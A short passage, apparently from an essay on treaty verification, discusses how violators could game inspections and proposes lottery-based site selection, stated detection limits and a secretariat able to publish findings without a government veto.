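A violator might try to place its own people on the inspection staff to learn which sites will be visited next. Choosing sites by lottery shortly before each visit would make that information less valuable. A violator could also cite a clean report as proof of innocence, even though the inspectors had found only that one site's figures were within the limits. Reports should therefore state how large a violation the test could have missed.

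The secretariat also needs protection from the governments that pay for it. If either rival could veto a finding, the secretariat would never report a violation by a great power. Its staff should be able to publish, without a vote, whether a gap exceeded the agreed limit and whether the second test confirmed it. Governments would still decide whether the gap was a violation and how to respond, but they would have to argue about a number that neither side had chosen after the fact.
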